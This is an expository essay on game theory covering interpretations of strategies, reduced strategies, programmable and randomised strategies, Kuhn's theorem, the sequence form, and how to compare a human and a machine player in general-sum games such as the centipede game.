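Rubinstein argued in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* (1991) that the usual interpretation of a strategy doesn't match the way game theorists use the term, and that this often causes confusion. He preferred to say that an equilibrium strategy describes a plan and the considerations that make it optimal. Osborne and Rubinstein develop this idea and apply it to the centipede game in their lecture notes, *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium* (2001). If the first mover plans to stop at node 1, the action listed for node 3 is not part of that plan, so it is better to read it as the second mover's belief about what the first mover would do there.

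On this reading it is odd to speak of "choosing" a strategy, since nobody chooses what another person believes. An economist who allows only simple strategies, such as doing the same thing at every node, is also assuming something about the players' beliefs as well as their plans. With three or more players, the reading has a further problem that doesn't arise with two, because a single entry in one player's strategy has to stand for the beliefs of all the others, who might disagree.

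One reply is that people can have good reason to plan for nodes they don't expect to reach. *Sequential Games* makes this point with a method it calls folding back, in which a player plans their last decision first. Suppose the first mover in the centipede game thinks the second mover would stop at node 2 with probability 0.9 and at node 4 with probability 0.8. At node 3, stopping is worth 4 and continuing 3.6, so the first mover plans to stop. At node 1, stopping is worth 2 and continuing is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3, so they plan to stop there too. This gives the complete strategy S.S, and the first mover planned the action at node 3 in order to choose one at node 1.

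However, the same player could have compared three simpler plans from the start. Stopping at once is worth 2, continuing and then stopping is worth 1.3, and continuing twice is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3.6 = 1.26. Stopping at once is best, and this player never needs to choose an action for node 3. *Sequential Games* accepts both methods as rational. So the reply shows that a full strategy can be a plan, but it doesn't show that every sensible plan must be one.

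Battigalli, Di Tillio and Samet (2012), in *Strategies and interactive beliefs in dynamic games*, agree with Rubinstein that the unused entries are beliefs, but attribute these beliefs to the player whose strategy it is. When people plan for a node, they are predicting their own behaviour there and may be wrong, since they don't hand over their moves to devices that carry out a strategy mechanically. If they could bind themselves in advance, doing so would be a move in a larger game and should appear in its tree.

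This dispute affects what one can prove. Battigalli and colleagues consider two firms that choose their output in turn. If the leader chooses high output, the payoffs, with the leader's first, are (3,1) if the follower chooses low and (0,0) if the follower chooses high. If the leader chooses low output, they are (2,2) if the follower chooses low and (1,3) if the follower chooses high. A rational follower therefore chooses low output after high and high output after low. In the standard analysis, the follower's strategy is a fact about the follower, so a leader who is sure that the follower is rational expects these responses and chooses high output to get 3 rather than 1.

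Battigalli and colleagues make assumptions only about what actually happens and what the players believe. A leader who plans low output can then be sure, before the game starts, that the follower will act rationally, because she expects the follower to respond with high output. She can also believe that the follower would respond to high output with high output, ruining them both, so she chooses low output and gets 1. The standard result also requires assuming that she would still believe the follower is rational after any move she might make, including those she doesn't intend to make.

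Battigalli and De Vito (2021), in *Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games*, model what each player would do at every node separately from what the player plans to do, which allows for mistakes. Suppose the second mover expected a stop at node 1 and sees the first mover continue. The second mover might take this for a slip and expect the first mover to stop at node 3 as planned, or might conclude that the first mover had a different plan all along. A model that treats plan and behaviour as the same thing cannot represent the slip. Others go further, as in *Behavior and deliberation*, whose models omit the unused entries and specify only the actual play of the game.

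All this applies to people who could in principle work out a complete plan. Roy (2005), in *What does Game Theory have to do with Plans?*, argues that strategies describe the plans of such ideal agents well enough, but that plans serve a different purpose for agents with limited minds, who must first work out what decision they are facing. Nobody starts a game of noughts and crosses with one of its 6 × 10⁶¹ complete plans in mind. Researchers can get complete strategies from people with some effort. In *Duopoly Strategies Programmed by Experienced Players*, Selten, Mitzkewitz and Uhlich (1997) asked people with experience of a game between two competing firms to write their strategies as computer programs.

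Rubinstein seems right that the standard definition of a strategy combines a plan with something else, and Battigalli and De Vito's separation of the two shows most clearly what the other part is. The distinction doesn't affect most calculations, because the payoff table is the same whether the entry for node 3 is an intention, a prediction or a fact.

### Reduced strategies

A reduced strategy names an action only at nodes that the player's own earlier planned actions do not rule out. In the centipede game, each player has three reduced strategies: S (stop at the first opportunity), C.S (continue, then stop) and C.C (continue both times), so the payoff table shrinks to nine cells.

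| | S | C.S | C.C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **S** | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **C.S** | 1, 4 | 4, 3 | 4, 3 |
| **C.C** | 1, 4 | 3, 6 | 6, 5 |

*Sequential Games* proves that this merges exactly the strategies that lead to the same ending against every possible opponent. Two strategies do so if and only if they leave the same nodes reachable and choose the same actions there. Some textbooks also merge strategies that lead to different endings with the same payoffs. No two endings of the centipede game have the same payoffs, so both methods merge the same strategies here.

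A player can have far fewer reduced strategies than full ones. In the 40-node centipede game, a player can stop at any of their 20 nodes or never stop, so they have 21 reduced strategies instead of 1,048,576. "Stop at the first opportunity" stands for 2¹⁹ = 524,288 full strategies, half of the total, because it leaves the player's 19 later actions open, while "never stop" stands for only one. In the binary tree, where a player's own moves rule out fewer nodes, the two players' totals fall from 32 and 1,024 to 8 and 64. In noughts and crosses, a player who has settled on an opening move needs replies to only 8 possible answers, so the number of plans for the first two turns falls from 6 × 10⁶¹ to 9 × 7⁸, or about 52 million.

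A player often needs only a reduced strategy. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues showed that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly, a result that Ismail cites. Finding a plan for each side that guarantees at least a draw is enough to prove a claim like this. Each plan has to answer every move the opponent might make, but it can ignore positions that only the player's own bad moves would lead to.

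Merging strategies discards what the players would do after a departure from the plan. S.S and S.C become the same strategy, although a second mover at node 2 would want to stop against S.S and continue against S.C. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that reduced strategies are enough to find Nash equilibria, but that subgame-perfect equilibrium needs the full definition because it tests a plan at every node. Merging also causes a practical problem if M intends to stop at node 1 but a faulty connection sends "continue", because the reduced strategy S contains no instruction for node 3.

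### What a machine's pure strategy is

The dispute about unused entries changes when the player is a machine, because Battigalli and colleagues' argument depends on people not delegating their moves to a device, and M is such a device. If M's program takes the current node as input, anyone with a copy can run it on node 3 and see what it does there, even if M always stops at node 1. The entry for node 3 is then a fact about the program rather than a plan or a belief.

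The simplest program of this kind is a lookup table that lists an action for each node where the player moves. Every pure strategy in a finite game can be written this way, so Ismail's assumption that every strategy is programmable in some agreed language always holds in principle for pure strategies. The table can be small even when the strategy space is large. In the 40-node centipede game, each of a player's million strategies is a list of only 20 actions.

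Designers of poker programs have long taken advantage of this. Gibson (2013), in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, explains that storing a separate entry for every pure strategy is impractical even for moderately sized games, because the number of strategies grows exponentially. The method he used stores numbers for each action at each decision point, so its memory grows only in proportion to the size of the game. Three-player limit Texas hold'em, with more than 10¹⁷ decision points, is too large even for this method, so programmers had to treat many different hands as if they were the same.

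A program does not need the table if the strategy follows a rule. In the game of Nim, players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. The winning rule is to write the heap sizes in binary and leave an even number of 1s in every column. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the binary numbers are 011, 100 and 101, and the middle column contains a single 1. Reducing the heap of 3 to 1 changes 011 to 001, which makes every column even. If every column is already even, any move will make at least one column odd, and a perfect opponent will win. A strategy must still specify an action in that position, so the program can take one object from the largest heap.

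This program is a few lines long and works for heaps of any size. With three heaps of up to 1,000 objects, a table would need about a billion rows to list the positions, and many more to list the nodes, since play can reach the same position by different sequences of moves.

Few strategies are as regular as this. If a player has *n* nodes with two actions each, a lookup table takes *n* bits, one per node, and there are 2ⁿ different tables. But fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ strings of 0s and 1s are more than ten bits shorter than the table, so there are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that short. Fewer than one strategy in a thousand is therefore regular enough to have such a program.

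Chess programs use a third method, calculating each move when they need it. The strategy exists even though nobody writes it out, as long as the program always returns the same legal move at the same node. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from the rewards of their actions, call a rule that covers every decision point a policy. Garrido-Merchán matches this term to strategies that may randomise separately at each decision point, so a pure strategy is a policy without randomness.

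Several features of software can break the condition. A program that runs for ten seconds may find a better move on a faster computer, so its strategy depends on both the code and the number of computing steps, which together determine it. Ismail's M comes with a given amount of computing power, which H is not allowed to change. M can also revise its solution during the game. If it announces that it will stop at node 3 but then recomputes and continues, its strategy at node 3 was to continue. A program that learns from one game to the next may act differently at the same node a week later, so its strategy is a function on the nodes of the whole series of games.

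Someone can have such a program without knowing its strategy. The board game Hex is an example. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, each trying to connect their own two sides, and a draw is impossible. A short argument proves that the first player can always win. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could place one stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if they were the second player. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so the first player would also win, which is a contradiction. The argument does not identify the winning moves, and Ismail noted in 2022 that Hex still had no analytical solution.

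A short program can nevertheless play Hex perfectly in principle by trying every possible continuation and picking a move from which it can force a win. On a board with 121 cells there are 121 × 120 = 14,520 ways to play the first two moves, and the number keeps multiplying with each further move, so the program would not finish choosing its opening move in any realistic amount of time. Someone could understand every line of the program and prove that it wins, and still not know where it would place its first stone.

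Reading the code can be a shortcut when the rule is as simple as the one for Nim, but no shortcut always works. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish. If M has a fixed limit on its computing steps, H can always discover its strategy by running a copy at every node where M might move. This takes 20 runs in the 40-node centipede game, but chess has far too many nodes for it to be feasible. Ismail's proof uses a centipede game, so H needs only a few runs to learn M's whole strategy there, but his assumption that H can take M's strategy as given in *every* game is much stronger.

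## Strategies that use chance

H can learn M's strategy by running a copy of M at every node, but only if M always makes the same choice at the same node. A program can instead leave some choices to chance, with either one random draw before the game or a new one at each node. In a game with perfect information, both methods can produce the same distribution of play.

### One draw or several

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. The player draws one pure strategy before the game and then follows it. A behaviour strategy assigns a probability distribution over actions to each of the player's nodes. The player makes a new draw at each node that play reaches.

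In the centipede game, a mixed strategy for the first mover might give S.S probability 0.1, S.C 0.3, C.S 0.45 and C.C 0.15. A behaviour strategy for the same player consists of only two numbers, the probabilities of stopping at node 1 and at node 3.

*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) defines a behaviour strategy as a mixed strategy in which the choices at different information sets are independent. In the example they are not independent, because the plans that stop at node 1 mostly continue at node 3, and the plans that continue at node 1 mostly stop at node 3. In *Mixed and Behavioral Strategies*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham give a more extreme case, in which a player uses the plan (A, G) with probability 0.6 and (B, H) with probability 0.4. If this player chooses A, the plan for the other node is always G.

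### Converting one kind into the other

We can picture the mixed strategy above as 100 first movers who each follow one pure strategy, in the same proportions. Ten follow S.S, 30 follow S.C, 45 follow C.S and 15 follow C.C. Forty of them stop at node 1, so the probability of stopping there is 0.4. Only the other 60 can reach node 3, and 45 of those would stop there, so the probability of stopping at node 3 is 45/60 = 0.75.

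It would be a mistake to count everyone whose plan says "stop" at node 3. There are 55 of them, but ten have already stopped at node 1. The general rule therefore uses a conditional probability:

probability of action *a* at node *x* = (total probability of the plans that allow play to reach *x* and choose *a* there) ÷ (total probability of the plans that allow play to reach *x*).

A plan allows play to reach *x* if it contains all of the player's own actions on the route to *x*.

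Suppose the second mover always continues. Under the mixed strategy, the game ends at node 1 with probability 0.4, at node 3 with probability 0.45 and at the end of the line with probability 0.15. The behaviour strategy gives the same probabilities, since 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 and 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, so the first mover's expected payoff is 3.5 either way. With 0.55 in place of 0.75, the last two probabilities would be 0.33 and 0.27, and the expected payoff would be 3.74.

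Multiplying the probabilities of the actions in each plan converts a behaviour strategy into a mixed one. For example, the plan S.S gets probability 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3.

| Pure strategy | Original mixed strategy | After conversion to a behaviour strategy and back |
|---|---|---|
| S.S | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| S.C | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| C.S | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| C.C | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The result differs from the original only in how it divides the probability of 0.4 between two plans that both stop at node 1. Two strategies are equivalent if they give the same probability of reaching each node, whatever the other player does. The two columns are equivalent.

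Mixed strategies can also be equivalent when none of their plans rules out a node. In the game where M sees H go left or right and then picks a direction, M could toss a coin between "always left" and "always right", or between "same way as H" and "opposite way". Both are equivalent to tossing a coin after H has moved, because H goes only one way in each game and M's reply to the other move is never used. Thompson (1952), in *Behavior Strategies in Finite Games*, a working paper for the RAND Corporation, showed that different behaviour strategies are equivalent only if they differ at nodes that the player's own choices rule out. Mixed strategies contain more redundancy because they also specify connections between choices that can't both occur in one game.

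### Kuhn's theorem

Harold Kuhn proved that if a player has perfect recall, every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy. The proof uses the conversion just described. Along any route through the tree, the conditional probabilities multiply to give the total probability of the plans that contain all the player's actions on that route. In the example, 0.6 × (0.15/0.6) = 0.15, which is the probability of C.C. The other player draws independently, so the probability of every ending stays the same.

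Perfect recall matters because a behaviour strategy can have only one distribution for each information set. If players remember their own actions, they have taken the same past actions to reach every node in the set. The same plans therefore lead to each node, and the conditional probability of each action is the same at all of them. With perfect information, this holds automatically because each information set contains only one node.

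According to Thompson, Norman Dalkey proved that every behaviour strategy has an equivalent mixed strategy, and Kuhn proved the harder converse. Thompson then proved that perfect recall is necessary as well as sufficient for that converse to hold. Foo and Schipper (2025), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, credit Kuhn's 1953 paper with proving necessity too, and note that most textbooks, and even Kuhn's own later lecture notes, prove only one direction.

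*Games in Extensive Form*, a set of lecture notes, gives two small examples of what goes wrong without perfect recall. In the first, which has the same structure as the forgetful penalty kick, the player mixes equally between left-left and right-right. To match this mixture, a behaviour strategy that chooses left with probability *p* the first time and *q* the second would need both *p*(1 − *q*) and (1 − *p*)*q* to be zero. That is possible only if the player always chooses left or always chooses right, so no behaviour strategy matches the mixture.

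In the other example, which involves absent-mindedness, a behaviour strategy has no equivalent mixed strategy. If the absent-minded driver makes one random draw before he sets off, he does the same thing at both exits, so no mixture of his pure strategies gives him more than the motel's payoff. He can get an expected payoff of 4/3 only by making a new draw at each exit.

Foo and Schipper study players who remember everything but don't know that some actions exist. These players can't randomize over all their plans in advance because they can't yet conceive of some of them. Kuhn's result still holds for the plans they can conceive of, as long as they never form false beliefs about past actions to explain how they reached their current position.

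### The probability of an action at a node

Ismail's 2022 paper defines a mixed strategy *s*ᵢ as a distribution over whole plans. Ismail then writes *s*ᵢ(*x*)(*a*ᵢ) for the probability that player *i* chooses action *a*ᵢ at node *x*, although a distribution over plans does not directly give this probability. Kuhn's theorem justifies the notation if it means the probability conditional on the plan reaching *x*, which is 0.75 at node 3 in the example. Ismail's proof uses the notation only at the root, which every plan reaches, so the conditional and unconditional probabilities are equal there.

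The theorem leaves the notation undefined at a node that the player's own plans rule out. If the first mover uses S.S with probability 0.7 and S.C with probability 0.3, play never reaches node 3 and the formula gives 0/0. *Games in Extensive Form* uses the unconditional probability of stopping, 0.7, while *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games* (von Stengel, 1999) allows any probability. The choice can't affect the result of the game, but it can affect whether a strategy is part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because subgame perfection depends on behaviour at every node. Defining strategies as behaviour strategies from the start would avoid the problem.

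The equivalence also assumes that the other player can't see the draw. Suppose M moves first and uses the mixed strategy from the example, and H has reached node 2. If H knows only the probabilities, continuing gives an expected payoff of at most 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 6 = 3.75, so H stops and gets 4. But if M drew its whole plan before the game and H can read it in M's memory, H can continue against C.C and stop against C.S, for an expected payoff of 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 4 = 4.5. H can't do this if M waits until node 3 to make a truly random draw. Ismail lets H read M's source code and copy its strategy, which gives H the probabilities but not necessarily the draw.

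### The sequence form

Someone who wants to compute with strategies needs a compact way to store them. A mixed strategy needs a probability for every pure strategy, and the number of pure strategies grows exponentially. A behaviour strategy is much smaller, but it makes the payoff formula awkward because the probabilities along each route multiply. The sequence form avoids both problems by storing the product for each sequence of a player's own actions. Writing S₁ for stopping at node 1 and so on, the example becomes:

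| First mover's own actions | ∅ | S₁ | C₁ | C₁S₃ | C₁C₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored probability | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Von Stengel calls this list a realization plan. It must start with 1 for the empty sequence and contain no negative numbers. At each of the player's nodes, the entries for the possible moves must add up to the entry they extend, as in 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 at node 1 and 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.6 at node 3. Any list that meets these conditions comes from some mixed strategy. Dividing an entry by the one it extends gives the probability of that move in the behaviour strategy, as in 0.45/0.6 = 0.75.

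Against a second mover who always continues, the first mover's expected payoff is 2 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.45 + 6 × 0.15 = 3.5. The payoff is linear in the stored numbers because each appears once, multiplied by a constant. A computer can therefore find a best reply with linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear formula under linear constraints.

The list has one entry for each action at each of the player's nodes, plus one for the empty sequence, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the tree. In a binary tree, making the game two moves longer makes the second mover's list about four times as long, but it squares the number of that player's reduced strategies and then multiplies the result by four.

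| Depth of binary tree | Second mover's nodes | Entries in the sequence form | Reduced pure strategies | Full pure strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 moves | 10 | 21 | 64 | 1,024 |
| 6 moves | 42 | 85 | 16,384 | about 4.4 trillion |
| 8 moves | 170 | 341 | about 1.07 billion | about 1.5 × 10⁵¹ |

The sequence form helps less in the 40-node centipede game, where each player's list has 41 entries, more than the 21 reduced strategies. It helps most when a player must prepare replies to many moves. Von Stengel's *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form* gives the example of a simplified poker game by Kuhn, in which a player has 13 information sets with two actions at each. That player has 8,192 pure strategies, but the sequence form has 27 entries.

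I. V. Romanovskii showed in 1962 how to solve two-person zero-sum games this way, but English-speaking researchers overlooked his paper for decades. The method extends to general-sum games, but finding an equilibrium then takes a more complicated algorithm than linear programming. In *Computing Normal Form Perfect Equilibria for Extensive Two-Person Games*, von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman compared the sequence form with reduced strategies in experiments and found that only the sequence form could handle larger games.

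*Finding mixed strategies with small supports in extensive form games* shows that every mixed strategy has an equivalent one whose list of pure strategies is no longer than the size of the game tree.

### Can a program carry out every mixed strategy?

In any game where a player has at least two actions to choose from, most mixed strategies have no program. A program is a finite string of symbols, so all programs can be listed in order of length. But the probability of stopping at node 1, for example, can be any real number from 0 to 1, and Georg Cantor proved that no list contains all of these numbers. Ismail's 2022 assumption that every mixed strategy is programmable in some agreed language is therefore false if taken literally.

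The exceptions are hard to find in practice, because a program can produce any probability whose digits it can compute. To stop with probability 1/√2, it can toss a fair coin to generate the binary digits of a random number one at a time, comparing each with the corresponding digit of 1/√2 until two differ. It then stops if the random number is smaller. This takes two tosses on average, but the number of tosses has no upper limit. A program with a fixed number of tosses can't produce even 0.4 exactly. With ten tosses there are 1,024 equally likely results, and the closest it can get is 410/1,024, or about 0.4004.

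Such small errors rarely matter, because a player's expected payoff is linear in their realization plan when the other player's strategy is fixed (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026, *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*). The first mover's payoffs in the centipede game range from 1 to 6, so changing the probability of stopping at node 1 by 0.0004 changes their expected payoff by at most 0.002.

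Exact probabilities matter more when one player is indifferent. At node 3, the first mover is indifferent if the second mover will stop at node 4 with probability exactly 2/3. If the second mover uses ten coin tosses and rounds up to 683/1,024, continuing is worth about 3.999 and the first mover should stop for 4. If the second mover rounds down to 682/1,024, continuing is worth about 4.002 and the first mover should continue. Rounding down instead of up barely changes the first mover's payoff, but it raises the second mover's expected payoff from 3 to about 5.67.

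Ismail's argument would still hold if it assumed only that M's strategy is programmable and let H choose any strategy. M is a program, so any strategy it uses is programmable by definition. H can always choose a pure strategy as a best reply, and a lookup table can store it.

Most software uses pseudorandom numbers, which a formula calculates from a starting number called a seed. Someone who knows the code, the seed and how many numbers the program has already used can predict every draw. If H knows all three, M's mixed strategy is in effect a pure strategy to H.

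### When randomising helps

Every finite game with perfect information has an equilibrium in pure strategies. Randomising never improves on the best pure reply to a fixed strategy, because a mixture's payoff is an average of its plans' payoffs. A mixture is therefore a best reply only if every plan in it is a best reply. Suppose the second mover stops with probability 0.5 at each node. Stopping at once gives the first mover 2, C.S gives 2.5 and C.C gives 2.75. The mixed strategy from the example gives 0.4 × 2 + 0.45 × 2.5 + 0.15 × 2.75, or about 2.34.

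In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock will lose to anyone who knows this, so players protect themselves by choosing at random. A perfect chess player does not need to randomise, because if White has a strategy that always wins, it wins even against an opponent who knows it.

A player who can commit to a strategy in advance may still do better with a random one, because it can give the other player just enough reason to continue. Randomising can also help a program that plays imperfectly. If a chess program always plays the same way, an opponent who beats it once can win every later game by repeating the same moves. Choosing at random among several good openings means the opponent has to find a way to beat each of them.

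A mixed strategy can also describe a group of people, none of whom randomises. A second mover who plays against a stranger from the group of 100 in the example can't know which plan the stranger follows, but at node 2 the second mover knows that the stranger is one of the 60 who continued. Three quarters of those 60 will stop at node 3, so continuing is worth at most 3.75. Stopping at node 2 is worth 4, so the second mover should stop.

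## General-sum payoffs and what it means to outperform the other player

A second mover who stops at node 2 because 4 is more than 3.75 is comparing two of their own payoffs. To judge whether H did better than M, we have to compare H's payoffs with M's. This works well in chess, but in general-sum games the two players' payoffs have no common unit, and one player can outscore the other by making both worse off.

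### What payoff numbers mean

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's payoffs represent how a person ranks gambles. To build the first mover's scale for the centipede game, we pick any two numbers for the worst and best endings, say 1 for stopping at node 2 and 6 for reaching the end of the game. We then ask the player which gamble between those two endings would be as good as stopping at node 3. If the answer is a 60% chance of reaching the end and a 40% chance of stopping at node 2, the payoff for stopping at node 3 is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4.

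Someone who started from 17 and 67 instead would get 47 for node 3. Each number on this second scale is ten times the first plus 7. Replacing *u* with α*u* + β, where α is positive, is called a positive affine transformation, and it never changes a player's choices. In the earlier calculation, the first mover should continue at node 3 if the probability *p* that the second mover will stop at node 4 is below two thirds. On the new scale, stopping is worth 47 and continuing is worth 67 − 30*p*, so the threshold is still two thirds.

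Changing the payoffs can change the player's best choice even if the endings stay in the same order. Squaring the original payoffs turns 3, 4 and 6 into 9, 16 and 36, and the player should then continue whenever *p* is below 20/27, or about 0.74. With these payoffs, the player is more willing to gamble.

If H gets 6 and M gets 5, H isn't necessarily better off, because each player's utility scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit. According to *Expected utility* (2002), economists of the 1930s and 1940s had rewritten their subject in terms of preferences, seemingly eliminating utility, when von Neumann and Morgenstern revived it. But the revived version describes one person at a time. The nineteenth-century economist Stanley Jevons wrote that he saw no way to compare the amount of feeling in one mind with that in another. Narens and Luce (1983), who quote him, thought later work had made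 only modest progress on the problem.

### Zero-sum, strictly competitive and general-sum games

In a zero-sum game, the two payoffs add up to zero at every ending. The zero point of each player's payoff scale is arbitrary, so a game whose payoffs always add up to some other constant is equivalent. Chess is an example when a win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. In a strictly competitive game, the players' preferences are opposed, meaning that one player likes ending *a* at least as much as ending *b* exactly when the other likes *b* at least as much as *a* (Osborne and Rubinstein 2001, *Lecture 12*).

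A strictly competitive game, in which the players rank the outcomes in opposite orders, is a rescaled zero-sum game only if they also rank gambles over those outcomes in opposite orders. Suppose both players in a chess game value a win at 1, a draw at 0.7 and a loss at 0. They rank the three results in opposite orders, but both prefer a draw to a coin toss for the win, which is worth only 0.5 to each. Because they share this preference, no rescaling of their payoffs can make the game zero-sum.

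*Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser, 2024) proves that if preferences are opposed over mixed strategies too, then *u*₂ = −α*u*₁ + β for some positive α. Player 2's payoff and the negative of player 1's payoff then represent the same ranking, so one must be a positive affine transformation of the other. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa relied on this result in 1957, and Aumann stated it in 1987. In 2009, Ilan Adler, Constantinos Daskalakis and Christos Papadimitriou complained that nobody had published a proof, and gave two for games with finitely many actions.

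By the theorem, a game is zero-sum up to rescaling only if its endings, plotted with one player's payoff on each axis, all lie on one downward-sloping straight line. The centipede game doesn't meet this condition, because both players get more at (4,3) than at (2,1). Its five endings form ten pairs, and the players prefer the same ending in six of them, disagreeing only about the four pairs of neighbouring endings.

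### What general-sum games lack

By von Neumann's minimax theorem, every finite zero-sum game has a value. The payoffs that the two players can guarantee themselves add up to the total payoff, so neither can get more unless the other makes a mistake. In the centipede game, which is not zero-sum, the first mover can guarantee 2 and the second mover 1. These guarantees add up to 3, but the players receive 11 in total if they play to the end, and the guarantees don't determine how they should share the other 8.

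Guaranteed payoffs can also be useless for choosing an action. In a game by Ismail, each player has three actions and both can get 100, but every action has a worst case of 0. His "optimin" criterion therefore excludes worst cases that the other player could bring about only by lowering their own payoff.

Equilibria are also less convenient in general-sum games than in strictly competitive ones. In a strictly competitive game, each player's strategy in a Nash equilibrium guarantees them the best payoff they can guarantee themselves, as *Strictly Competitive Games* explains. Equilibria are therefore interchangeable. If there are several, each player can choose their strategy from any of them, and the result is still an equilibrium with the same payoffs.

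The earlier game between two firms shows that this does not hold in general. In one equilibrium, the leader chooses high output and the follower's strategy is to do the opposite of whatever the leader does, for payoffs of (3,1). In another, the leader chooses low output because the follower would choose high output in any case, for payoffs of (1,3). If the leader plays its strategy from the first equilibrium and the follower plays its strategy from the second, both choose high output and get nothing.

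Third, general-sum games lack an agreed definition of winning. In the 2023 version of his paper, Ismail says that non-zero-sum games have "no clear-cut definition of victory or defeat", and the 2024 journal version describes general-sum games in similar terms. He needs a way to compare H with M, so he supplies his own definition.

### The repeated contest and two definitions

Many games favour one seat, as chess favours White. Ismail therefore has H and M play each game twice, once with H moving first and once with M moving first, and add up their payoffs. They repeat this pair of games *k* times. In the 2022 version, Ismail says that player *i* outperforms player *j* if, for every *k*,

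*u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ) > *u*ⱼ(*s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ),

where *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the strategies the two players actually use. In the 2023 version, it is enough that *i* has *some* strategy *s̄*ᵢ for which

*u*ᵢ(*s̄*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ) > *u*ⱼ(*s̄*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ).

The explanation in words stayed almost the same, although the formula changed a lot.

Both definitions compare expected payoffs, so luck doesn't count. If the players use the same strategies every time, *k* makes no difference, because it multiplies both totals equally. It matters only when judging from results who is better. Ismail suggests that 20 repetitions may be enough in chess, and that backgammon needs more because of the dice. Whether 20 is enough in chess depends on how much better one player is. A player who wins 25% of games, draws 60% and loses 15% is clearly better, but would fail to finish ahead in about three out of ten 20-game matches.

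### The need for a common unit

Suppose M always continues in the centipede game. H continues throughout when moving first, but stops at node 2 when moving second. H gets 6 + 4 = 10 and M gets 5 + 1 = 6, so H outperforms M.

Multiplying the second mover's payoffs by ten in both games is a positive affine transformation, so every preference and every best reply stays the same. But H then gets 6 + 40 = 46 and M gets 50 + 1 = 51, so M outperforms H. If we multiply M's payoffs by ten in both seats instead, M outperforms H however the two play, because M's lowest possible total becomes 20 and H's highest is 12.

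Strictly competitive games don't have the first of these problems. If *u*₂ = −α*u*₁ + β, and the game in which H moves first ends at *a* while the game in which M moves first ends at *b*, then H's lead over the two games is

(*u*₁(*a*) + *u*₂(*b*)) − (*u*₂(*a*) + *u*₁(*b*)) = (1 + α)(*u*₁(*a*) − *u*₁(*b*)).

Since 1 + α is positive, H leads exactly when H did better as first mover than M did. In chess, if the players swap seats, rescaling one seat's payoffs can therefore change the size of the lead but not who has it. In general-sum games, rescaling can also change who leads, even when the players swap seats.

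One reply is that real contests have a unit for payoffs, such as points in chess, chips in poker or money in experiments. This is a good answer for tournaments, and Ismail's argument relies on experimental payoffs of this kind. But a rational H who dislikes risk may not maximise expected points or money. It is safer to assume that M does, because its designers can make it do so.

We can also do without a common unit by comparing the players seat by seat. H is ahead if H gets more than M in each seat, first mover and second mover. No rescaling of a seat's payoffs can reverse this, but under this rule some contests have no winner. In the example above, H does better as first mover (6 against 1) and M does better as second mover (5 against 4), which is why the change of unit could reverse the result.

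### Getting ahead by stopping at once

Even with an agreed unit, finishing ahead can be a poor aim. Let H stop at the first opportunity in both seats, and let M stop at node 1 with probability *q* when it moves first. When H moves first, the game ends at (2,1) and H leads by 1. When M moves first, H trails by 1 if M stops and leads by 3 if M continues, because H then stops at node 2. H's expected lead is

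1 + 3(1 − *q*) − *q* = 4(1 − *q*).

This is positive unless M is certain to stop at node 1. If M always continues, H gets 6 and M gets 2. If H also always continued, each would get 11.

Under the 2022 definition, H outperforms M only by playing this way, but under the 2023 definition it is enough that H could. Two players who always continue and get 11 each therefore outperform each other in the 2023 sense, so the 2023 definition can't be used to rank players.

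The 2023 definition gives odd results in chess too. If any strategy would beat a strong engine over a pair of games, a beginner outperforms the engine, because that strategy is one of the beginner's possible strategies. The definition only requires that such a strategy exists, whether or not H knows it. It makes more sense if H can study M's strategy first, as Ismail assumes.

In the centipede game, M can avoid being outperformed in the 2023 sense only by setting *q* = 1, which means always stopping at node 1 when it moves first. Ismail requires that a superhuman machine never be outperformed, so such a machine has to give up all the gains from cooperation when it moves first. It can still always continue when it moves second, because H can never lead by more than 1 in that game, and M's lead of 1 in the other game cancels this. If H continues too, M gets 2 + 5 = 7 over the two games, compared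 with 11 if both players always continued. The 2022 definition is better because it describes what happened, but it also ignores how much the players get. If M always continues, H can instead continue throughout as first mover and stop at node 4 as second mover. H then gets 12 and M gets 8. The lead is 4 again, although H has twice as much as before and M has four times as much.

### Relative payoffs and unbeatable imitation

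Economists had already studied players who care only about their lead. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Unbeatable Imitation*, start from a symmetric game, in which both players have the same actions and payoffs. If π(*x*, *y*) is the payoff from playing *x* against *y*, the relative payoff is

Δ(*x*, *y*) = π(*x*, *y*) − π(*y*, *x*).

The game with relative payoffs is always zero-sum, because one player's lead is the other's deficit. Ismail's contest is symmetric, since each player plays in both roles, so outperforming the other player means getting a positive relative payoff in the contest.

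Duersch and colleagues got the idea for their paper from an experiment in which people played against computer programs in a game between two competing firms. On average, people easily beat every program except one that copied whichever player had earned more in the previous round. The researchers then asked how far ahead of such a copier an opponent could get if the opponent knew the copier's rule, never made a mistake and cared only about the lead.

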